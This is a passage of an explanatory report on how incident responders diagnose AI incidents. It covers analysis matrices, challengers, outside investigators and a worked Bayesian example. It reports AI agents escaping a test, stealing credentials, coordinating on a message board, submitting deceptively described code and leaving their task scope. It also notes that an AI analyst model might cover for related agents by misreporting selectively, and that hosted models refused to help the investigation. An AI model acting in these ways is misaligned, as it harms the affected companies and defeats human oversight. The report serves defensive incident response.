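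Heuer foresaw some of this. He called the count "only a rough ranking", allowed a double mark for strong contradictions, and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. But a double mark against the intruder explanation in the last row only ties it with the agent explanation at two, because the scale has too few steps to represent the difference between 1.5 and 50.

The count also ignores how common each explanation was to begin with, and how strongly the consistent evidence supports it. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook handles the second point better than Heuer does, by having analysts score from 0 to 4 how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true. But analysts then add up the scores, so an explanation that makes one finding nearly impossible loses at most four points, which it can recover from a few unremarkable findings elsewhere.

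Defenders of the method can reply that even a flawed table is easier to criticise than an intuition. Heuer recommended the method partly because it leaves an audit trail. If two responders disagree about the 2:10 alert, they can find the cell where they differ and discuss it. A reviewer can also see that the team gave the tool-call timing the same weight as an omission from a report. The method could therefore be worth using even if the count were worthless, provided the table records how people actually reasoned.

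### Testing the matrix on analysts

Dhami's team tested the method on 50 trainee analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly chose 25 to receive half a day of ACH training before the test. The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his language, along with how common each was in every tribe. The correct answer had a probability of 46%.

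| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

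The trained analysts were more thorough in several ways but hardly more accurate, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The training seems to have drawn the analysts' attention away from the population figures, which ACH does not mention. Four-fifths of the trained analysts also gave at least two tribes the same rank, so a tie like the one in the 2:10 table is common.

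The trial also weakens the audit-trail argument. Among trained analysts, the final conclusion matched the judgements in the matrix in only 16 of 25 cases. Among untrained analysts, it matched the preceding reasoning in all 16 cases where their notes allowed a comparison. So for about a third of the trained analysts, a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood why the analyst reached the conclusion. A colleague could at least have seen the mismatch on paper and asked about it.

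Only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. Adding up both sides is usually the better strategy, but the trial therefore tested ACH as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it. Only four untrained analysts relied solely on supporting evidence, which suggests that the bias ACH is supposed to correct was less common than its supporters assume.

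The trial had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed an improvement of 25 percentage points. The task also supplied every possible answer, so the trial could not test whether ACH helps people think of new ones. Dhami and colleagues argue that the method should have worked best on a problem this tidy, and that real intelligence work is harder. Their argument is persuasive for the steps that weigh evidence, but less so for the steps that look for missing explanations and evidence.

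*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts had assigned and found that the untrained group was slightly more accurate. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, people using ACH gave weight to evidence that did not really distinguish between the hypotheses, which is the mistake the matrix is meant to prevent. In an experiment based on intelligence about Iraq's weapons, the version of ACH taught by the UK Cabinet Office had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence mattered, but the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

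The most relevant result for lock-in comes from a small 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami's team also describes. Among 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias in those with no experience of analysis, but not in those with some. It did not make people more willing to switch hypotheses.

### When the true explanation is missing

A comparison cannot select an explanation that nobody has included. Hugging Face's list of suspects in July 2026, for example, did not include agents that had escaped from a laboratory's own test. Heuer acknowledged that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, which is why ACH begins with a group discussion.

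Kämmer's results suggest that an incomplete list does harm mainly when people choose a final answer. Students whose list lacked the correct diagnosis still wrote it down for 66% of patients, almost as often as students who had no list. But when they had written it down, they chose it as their final answer about 65% of the time, compared with 77% for students without a list. These two percentages assume that everyone who gave the right final answer had also written it down. The experiment was not designed to test this difference, which may be due to chance. If it is real, people can think of an explanation and then drop it because the official list does not mention it.

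A column for "something else" would always come out best in a count of inconsistencies, because an unspecified explanation makes no predictions that evidence could contradict. It is more useful as a warning that if every named explanation requires something improbable, the team should stop ranking them and look for another. In the 2:10 table, each column has at least one inconsistency, but those against the agent are mild. If the team then learned that nobody had told the agent to avoid outside connections, all three explanations would have serious problems. The agent could not have been knowingly exceeding its scope, and the other two explanations would still have trouble accounting for traffic that coincided with its tool calls.

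A hidden cause is harder to deal with because it may leave no evidence. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised the United States after its intelligence agencies had reported "no indication" that India would test soon. The agencies should have expected to find no indication if India was concealing its preparations. Heuer therefore distinguishes unproven explanations, for which there is no evidence, from disproved ones, which the evidence contradicts. He advises analysts to keep the unproven ones on the list.

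If responders always followed this advice, they could never rule out an escaped AI, because finding no trace of one could always mean that it was hiding well. Heuer allows analysts to reject concealment after a systematic search, but responders need to know how likely their search is to find a hidden agent. If it would find 80% of hidden agents, a clean result is five times as probable when there is no hidden agent as when there is one. If it would find only 10%, a clean result is very weak evidence that there is no hidden agent. Responders can estimate this figure by planting harmless traces and counting how many the search finds.

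### A hurried team and a rare event

None of these trials involved a team responding to a live AI incident. The benefit of a specific list is the result most likely to carry over, because responders probably lack knowledge more often than doctors do. Students took about a minute longer per patient with such a list, and even a hurried team can spare that. *Augmentation or erosion?* predicts that AI tools for doctors will help most when they supply relevant knowledge and help distinguish between competing diagnoses, although nobody has tested that directly.

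The size of the gain will not carry over to AI incidents. Medicine has had centuries to compile the causes of breathlessness, and Kämmer's cases were textbook examples of common conditions. A list of causes for AI incidents can draw on only a few well-documented ones. Before May 2026, such a list might not have included agents that use a package server as a message board. The list probably has to grow with each investigation, and responders should know that the cause of the next incident may not be on it.

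Considering the opposite should also transfer reasonably well, since it addresses a bias that researchers have found in several occupations and takes almost no time. The case for debiasing training is weaker because responders may go years between serious incidents, and the effects of Morewedge's game are documented for only a few months. There is little reason to use general reminders to beware of bias.

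Pausing to use a list doesn't necessarily disrupt a responder's thinking. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions did not reduce diagnostic accuracy, including one that put 30 participants under extra time pressure. But a written case doesn't change during an interruption, whereas an agent may read several more passwords while the responder uses the list.

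The full ACH procedure is too slow for the first hour, and the trials give little reason to think that responders lose much by skipping it. Heuer thought practised analysts could absorb its main ideas and keep the eight steps for controversial questions. The most useful part for a responder is asking whether each piece of evidence would look any different under another explanation. The last step, writing down what evidence would change the team's mind, is also useful because it makes that evidence harder to explain away when it arrives. A full matrix makes more sense once the team has contained the incident and is deciding whether to restart, because it then has time to argue about individual cells.

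## Does an assigned challenger or a fresh observer help?

With checklists and matrices, responders check their own reasoning. The alternative is to have somebody else check it. A challenger is a person or team assigned to argue against the working diagnosis, but people without that assignment also raise useful objections.

Suppose the team handling the 2:10 a.m. alert believes that a misconfiguration caused it. Four kinds of people might dispute that:

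- **Devil's advocate.** The incident lead asks a colleague to argue that the agent knowingly exceeded its scope. The colleague may not believe it.
- **Sincere dissenter.** One of the engineers really does think the agent did it.
- **Newcomer.** Somebody arrives for the morning shift and has not spent the night defending a theory.
- **Outside investigator.** Another organisation sends people to examine the evidence, usually after the team has contained the incident.

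A lead can quickly appoint a devil's advocate but can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, so it matters whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

### Playing the part or meaning it

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an expert's recommendation. They did better when they also received a critique of the expert's assumptions. Receiving a complete rival plan had no clear advantage over receiving the expert's recommendation alone. This is encouraging for responders, because a challenger who cannot explain an alert may still notice that the team's explanation depends on a log nobody has read. But the recommendation in these experiments came from a stranger, and a team has more reason to defend a diagnosis that it reached itself and has acted on for hours.

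Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared role-played disagreement with real disagreement in two 2001 papers. People produced more and better ideas after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing a devil's advocate, even when they knew the advocate held the view being argued. Hearing a devil's advocate could also lead people to think up more arguments for what they already believed. Nemeth's team measured people's ideas, not whether they reached a correct answer, so these experiments don't show that a sincere dissenter would have corrected a wrong diagnosis.

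Two German experiments are closer to the problem responders face. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 managers and employees into groups of three and recorded which information they asked for. Groups whose members disagreed from the start were less inclined to seek only information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this tendency less than real disagreement did. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring decision. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and only the combined facts showed which candidate was best. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong favourite. They succeeded more often when members began by disagreeing, even if every member's first choice was wrong.

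That last result suggests that disagreement helps partly by getting people to share what they know. A response team could find out whether it already has a dissenter by asking everyone to write down a diagnosis before the discussion starts, which takes a minute or two. But this would not have been enough at OpenAI on 5 July if nobody in the discussion knew about the message board.

### Israel's devil's advocate

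In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis still call this theory "the concept". Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Southern Command, wrote reports on 1 and 3 October saying that an Egyptian military exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

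Israel therefore had a sincere dissenter who was right, but his argument never reached the decision-makers. After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments, known as *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, experienced officers in the department write papers that contradict the prevailing view or explore an unwelcome change that nobody expects. They send these papers straight to the director of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. A superior therefore cannot hold up their papers, as one did with Siman-Tov's.

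The department's effect is hard to judge because there is no public tally of the assessments it has changed, and a surprise it helped to prevent would leave little trace. Its most prominent test came with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli newspapers later reported that the head of the department had warned in the preceding weeks against assuming that Hamas was deterred. If those reports are accurate, the department challenged the assessment as it was meant to but did not change it.

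Suppose a department that has to disagree objects to 95% of wrong assessments and 90% of right ones. The likelihood ratio of an objection is 95 / 90, or about 1.06, so a busy general learns almost nothing from the objection alone. If an analyst objects to only 30% of wrong assessments and 5% of right ones, the ratio is 6. Siman-Tov's reports deserved attention partly because he did not write such reports routinely. The department's papers can still be valuable, but only if the general reads the arguments and checks the evidence in them.

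### Imagining that the diagnosis was wrong

A premortem gives everyone on the team the job of objecting. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. This lets people who would hesitate to criticise the plan do so without seeming disloyal.

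Klein designed the premortem for plans, but it is easy to adapt to a diagnosis. The lead of the 2:10 response could say, "It is Friday, and the misconfiguration theory has turned out to be wrong. How did we find out?" To answer, the team has to think of evidence against the theory as well as alternatives to it. One engineer might answer that the traffic continued after someone corrected the setting, which the team can check immediately.

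The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. In his article, Klein credits research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) with showing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%. The experiments examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, but could not score whether those reasons were correct. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington also attributed the effect to being told that the outcome was certain, rather than to looking back from the future. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it did. The experiment could not establish whether people had been too confident before, so the reduction may not have been an improvement.

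### Fresh eyes

The best evidence that a fresh observer helps comes from nuclear simulators. In 1984 David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced crews. According to James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990), the crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, which only people who came to the problem from outside the crew caught.

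Newcomers also cause problems. Cooper and colleagues (1982) collected 1,089 reports of mishaps and near misses in anaesthesia, 96 of which involved one anaesthetist taking over from another during an operation. In 28 of these, the person taking over discovered the problem, and in 10 the handover contributed to it. These counts could overstate the benefit of handovers if staff find it easier to remember and report a rescue than a gap in what they told a colleague. In a German trial published in 2022, Meersch and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,800 surgical patients to have one anaesthetist throughout or a complete change of anaesthetist during the operation. The rates of death, readmission and serious complications were similar in both groups. However, the trial tested replacing the anaesthetist, so its results may not apply to adding an observer to an existing team.

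A newcomer also has to bring a fresh view of the evidence. Three Mile Island's newcomers had mixed success, and one of them was as baffled as the crew he joined. Other newcomers learn the team's answer before seeing the evidence. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed how much that can matter in a study of five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case some years earlier. They did not recognise the prints, and a colleague told them that this was a notorious pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stuck to the original judgement.

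The sample was only five people, but the cause of the reversals is unusually clear because the prints were the same. For an AI incident, this suggests giving the morning engineer the agent's log before the ticket marked "misconfiguration". The engineer will take longer to catch up and may repeat some of the night shift's checks. If there is no time for that, the team can at least separate what it has observed from what it has concluded, so the engineer knows which parts to doubt.

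### The shift technical adviser

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to put a fresh observer on every shift. From 1980 it required nuclear plants to have a shift technical adviser with a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, who understood how the reactor behaved in accidents. While the operators dealt with alarms and valves, the adviser, who did not operate the controls, was supposed to work out what the whole plant was doing and advise the supervisor.

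The adviser had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes, but did not have to stay there. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the emergency cooling less than five minutes into the accident, so an adviser would probably have missed that decision. But the core stayed covered for well over an hour afterwards, so the adviser would have had plenty of time to ask why the pressure was low if there was too much water.

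The role was weak by design, because an engineer who had never run a reactor had little standing with a crew that ran one every day, and the supervisor could ignore the engineer's advice. The commission had always regarded the post as something of a stopgap until control rooms and operators' qualifications improved. In a 1985 policy statement, it let plants combine the role with that of a senior operator who had the right education, and said it preferred this arrangement. A combined adviser knows the plant and has authority, but if the same person is also directing the crew, nobody is free to observe the situation independently.

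The commission's decision shows which problem it considered more serious, but not how often either kind of adviser corrected a diagnosis. An AI response team faces the same choice. The people who know the agents well are probably already busy revoking credentials, and someone who is free to stand back may not know what a normal log looks like. If the team can spare someone who knows the agents, it would make sense to appoint that person as the adviser and forbid them to type commands.

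### What a challenge costs

The most obvious drawback of a challenger is delay. On 19 July, a debate before the first stop would have given OpenAI's agents time to read more secrets. A challenger does less harm by working while containment is under way. The challenge also has to end in a test, or it will only encourage vagabonding, which means moving from one diagnosis to another without testing any of them.

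Treating a sincere dissenter as a devil's advocate can also turn his objections into a ritual and make him easier to ignore. During the Vietnam War, George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued sincerely against escalation. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described in *The Atlantic* in 1968 how colleagues made Ball their in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time, so he could feel he had done his duty and they could feel they had listened.

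Teams without an assigned challenger also ignore dissenters, as happened to the two junior doctors who doubted a diagnosis of heart failure. A team can make objections harder to ignore by requiring anyone who overrules one to write down the evidence against it. The next shift can also check that written reason.

A successful challenge may replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, as probably happened to the fingerprint examiners. Whether challenges help overall depends on how often the working diagnosis is right. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and a challenger persuades the team to abandon 40% of wrong diagnoses and 15% of right ones. In 100 incidents, the team abandons 0.40 × 20 = 8 wrong diagnoses and 0.15 × 80 = 12 right ones, so it would have done better without the challenger. To break even, the challenger would have to be four times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis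 as a right one. The ratio actually needed is higher, because a team that gives up a wrong diagnosis may adopt another wrong one.

An objection that fails to change the diagnosis may still be a good enough reason to contain the system.

### Three outsiders at OpenAI

In the best-documented case of outsiders examining a serious AI incident, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and originally had two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, making six days in total.

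The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and anything before 26 June or after 13 July were also out of scope.

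They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. But they could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. This was a cautious step for containment, but it ruled out replay tests like those AISI ran on Mythos 5.

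OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in a private version for OpenAI, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flagged in the text. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

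Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, doubted that this amounted to independence. They credited OpenAI with letting outsiders in but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but stand by their conclusions.

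There is good evidence that OpenAI did not dictate those conclusions. The investigators' account of the agents' motives differed from OpenAI's earlier account, and OpenAI kept supplying data that could change their minds. The restrictions on what they could look at are a more serious problem. Investigators who reason independently can still reach the wrong diagnosis when someone else has selected the evidence, and these investigators nearly did. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt later described the team's understanding as having "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it received much fuller data. For the first two visits, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage in the agents' project, when it was the name of one of the main organising agents.

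This case doesn't show that outsiders are less prone to error than insiders. The outside investigators had time to revise their account, and they had the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face mostly lacked when it formed its view of the motive. OpenAI's staff had the same reasoning, so the investigators probably also benefited from being told to look into motives and having no other work.

### Terms for the next inquiry

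METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, these investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, then trace the behaviour to its cause, for instance by finding out whether particular training runs had rewarded it. They would also judge whether the company's planned fix deals with that cause.

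For a full investigation, investigators would need to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally the company would also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects all this to take weeks or months. The August inquiry did much of the work on models, staff and transcripts but almost none of the work on training, so it could explain what the agents wanted but not why they had come to want it.

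Companies have since offered outsiders better access, on varying terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free computing worth $400,000 raises a concern under that standard, although no outside group could easily have paid for it.

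Anthropic has also used its power to redact outside reviews differently from case to case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows.

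None of this helps in the first hours, before outsiders arrive. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a discussion forum post, sensibly suggests that the company reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but leave an independent evaluator to certify the final account. The evaluator would have secure access to the evidence, the expertise to dispute the company's reading of it, and enough authority to recommend safeguards.

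### Can an AI be the second reader?

An AI model is available at 2:10 a.m., has no shift to finish and can read more than any human colleague. Hugging Face relied on AI models in July. Its monitoring software used a language model to sort through security alerts, which is how the company noticed the break-in. When hosted models refused to help with the investigation, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which helped it list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Running the model in-house also meant that the log, which contained the stolen credentials, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Safeguards on hacking material also blocked OpenAI's investigators until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those safeguards.

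Investigators may have no alternative to using AI because there is so much evidence. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts from the OpenAI inquiry to 10,000 novels. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned that their reliance on AI could weaken the inquiry.

Language models can be anchored, just as people can. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun found that models' answers shifted towards hints in the question. Telling the model to ignore the hint, reason step by step or reflect on its answer was not enough to prevent this. Supplying information from several angles, so that no single hint dominated, worked better. Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that anchoring was common in language models, though models that reasoned at length were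 somewhat less affected. Both teams tested models that are now old, and newer ones may be less susceptible. Until someone has tested those, it is safer not to begin a request with "we think this is a misconfiguration".

The AI's answer can then anchor the responders. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect when 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

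Good advice does help. In a trial with 70 clinicians in the United States, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system designed to work with doctors. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored about 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and those who had only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not significant. But the AI was usually right, so the trial is weak evidence about which order protects people when the AI is wrong, which is more likely with a new kind of incident than with a textbook disease.

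### When the analyst is related to the suspect

The investigators at OpenAI relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol as their analyst. Around 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the others ran on another OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues report mistakes that any model might have made, such as a chart that left out a large amount of data and a made-up list of differences between two sets of transcripts. They were more troubled that the analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

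In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming. One of its reasons was that the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the rest of the gang approved.

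A second reader helps to the extent that they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose one reader misses 20% of the deceptive passages in a set of transcripts. If a second reader is equally good and their mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's, both will miss only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the passages. But if the second reader misses 90% of what the first missed, both will miss 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%, so the second reading adds very little. The team may still feel much safer because two readers agreed.

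Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

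Deception would be worse than shared blind spots because the errors would be deliberate. An analyst that wanted to protect another agent could report ordinary passages faithfully and misreport only the few that mattered, so humans who checked a random sample would find excellent work. Wijk and colleagues did not notice their analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have detected it. They also note that Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading about such cooperation might have made the idea more salient to it.

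Responders can reduce these risks by choosing an analyst from a different developer, giving it the raw records without their own diagnosis, and having people read the passages its conclusion depends on. They can also mix in transcripts they already know to be deceptive and count how many the analyst reports. This would measure carelessness and undue sympathy quite well, but it would be a weaker test for deliberate deception, because a capable analyst might recognise the planted transcripts and report only those honestly.

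## How would a team handle a live alert?

At 3:40 on a Tuesday morning, a firewall flags a burst of odd traffic from the servers where a company trains AI agents. The traffic is going to an outside address that nobody on call recognises. The case and its numbers are invented, but the outline follows the ROME incident at Alibaba, which the model's developers describe in *Let It Flow* (2025).

The team on call thinks a misconfiguration is the most likely cause, at 55%. It gives 30% to an outside intruder, 10% to an agent acting outside its task, and 5% to any other cause. The table below shows the team's plan for the night. "Tested" means that somebody has tried the step in a controlled experiment in some field, and "borrowed" means that another field uses the step, or something close to it, without such a trial. Nobody has tested any of these steps on a live AI incident.

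| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contain before knowing the cause | Borrowed | Computer security |
| List the rival explanations | Tested | Medical students did better if the list contained the answer |
| Give each explanation a probability and update it | Untested | No trial with incident responders |
| Write down what would overturn the diagnosis | Borrowed | Intelligence analysis |
| Keep a list of unexplained observations | Untested | None |
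| Review the diagnosis at fixed times | Borrowed | Repeated checks in nuclear control rooms |
| Separate observation from inference at handover | Borrowed | Medicine, which has tested structured handovers but not this feature alone |
| Explain what is left over before restarting | Borrowed | Nuclear regulation |

### Contain at once or wait?

A 10% chance that an agent is responsible is well above the threshold at which a cheap pause is worthwhile, and the team would take much the same step against an intruder. The reasons to wait are that stopping the training wastes expensive computing time and that the traffic may be the best evidence the team will get. In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel.

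A partial stop can preserve some of the evidence. At 3:52 the team blocks all outgoing traffic from the training servers, pauses the run that set off the alert and copies the logs. It lets the other runs continue, and the firewall still records every attempt to connect to the outside. The agents could still damage systems inside the company, so the team also cuts the servers off from the internal network. If it can't do that, it should stop every run and search old logs for earlier alerts.

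Better tools would make this choice easier. OpenAI is developing a way to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation, and a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, it went much further than a partial stop and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

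### Where the starting probabilities come from

The team might look for its starting probabilities in the catalogue of agent incidents that Wang and colleagues compiled for their reconstructions. The catalogue contains 199 eligible incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, sorted by root cause. The last two columns below show overlapping subsets of these incidents.

| Root cause | All incidents | In developers' own evaluations | Caused real-world harm |
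|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (the agent obeyed text from a web page, email or similar source) | 82 | 0 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority (it took a drastic step that people would normally have to confirm) | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| Goal overreach (it left its scope to reach its goal) | 27 | 21 | 10 |
| Wrong target (it acted on the wrong database, recipient or amount) | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard (it broke an explicit rule) | 8 | 0 | 7 |
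| Other | 30 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **199** | **30** | **72** |

Training servers resemble an evaluation environment more than an office, and 21 of the 30 evaluation incidents involved goal overreach. An engineer would be wrong to treat that share as a 70% starting probability that an agent has left its scope, because the table omits other causes of an alert. Wang and colleagues included only incidents that resulted from an action the agent chose, and they excluded faults in the developer's own infrastructure, so a plain misconfiguration could not appear in the table, however common it is.

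Reported incidents are also a poor sample of alerts because hardly anyone writes about false alarms. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a year, and agents cause 10 of them while wrong settings cause the other 990. If half of the agent cases become public but only one in a thousand of the others does, the public will hear of five agent cases and about one wrong setting. Agents would account for more than 80% of the published cases but only 1% of the alerts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

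The counts also depend on who found the cases. In the catalogue, prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. The root-cause labels are uncertain too. When another AI model labelled those 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, its root cause matched the original for 55.

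The catalogue is more useful once the team suspects an agent, because it can help them decide what to check first. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 harmful incidents, so the team shouldn't assume that somebody manipulated the agent. The company's own closed tickets are a better source than the catalogue for the starting probabilities, since they include the routine cases. But if earlier teams closed tickets too soon, the tickets will exaggerate how common misconfigurations are. Reopening a few at random would give some idea of how often that happened.

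### Two pieces of evidence

By 4:30 the team has found similar alerts in three other runs. A wrong setting might affect only one server, so the team estimates that alerts would recur like this in 20% of misconfigurations. It estimates 30% for an intruder and guesses 30% for an unlisted cause. Its estimate is 60% for agents acting outside their task, because agents trained in the same way may do the same thing.

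At 5:30 an engineer finishes comparing the alert times with the training records and finds that the alerts coincide with the agents' tool calls. The team thinks the probability of such a match is 90% if the agents are responsible, 10% if the cause is a misconfiguration and 5% if it is an intruder. It guesses 20% if the cause is something not on its list.

The team updates the probability of each explanation with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the new evidence under that explanation, then divides the products by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

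| | Misconfiguration | Intruder | Agent outside its task | Unlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Likelihood of recurring alerts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Product | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.275 |
| **After dividing by 0.275** | **40%** | **33%** | **22%** | **5%** | |
| Likelihood of matching tool calls | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
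| Product, using unrounded figures | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| **After dividing by 0.264** | **15%** | **6%** | **74%** | **4%** | |

After the first clue, misconfiguration is still the most likely explanation, so the team is right to keep it as the working diagnosis. After the second clue, an agent acting outside its task is about five times as likely as a misconfiguration.

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent given the cause, so that seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. That may be false. If the wrong setting is in the route that agents use for ordinary tool calls, alerts would recur across runs and coincide with tool calls even if every agent was behaving properly. If the team allows for this by raising the likelihood of the second clue under misconfiguration from 10% to 40%, the probability of the agent explanation becomes 51% and that of misconfiguration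 42%.

The result also depends on the team's guesses for an unlisted cause. If the team had guessed 90% for both clues, the unlisted cause would have ended at 37% and the agent at 49%. Nobody can say how probable a clue is under a cause they haven't thought of, so the 4% in the table is not very reliable.

A test could settle the first doubt, though more calculation would settle neither. The team can have a script make the same ordinary tool calls with no agent choosing them. If a wrong setting is to blame, the script should set off the firewall too. Suppose it doesn't, and that this result is nine times as probable if the agents are responsible as it is with a misconfiguration. Even starting from the more cautious estimates of 51% for the agents and 42% for a misconfiguration, the odds rise to about 11 to 1 in favour of the agents.

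### How the same team could lock in

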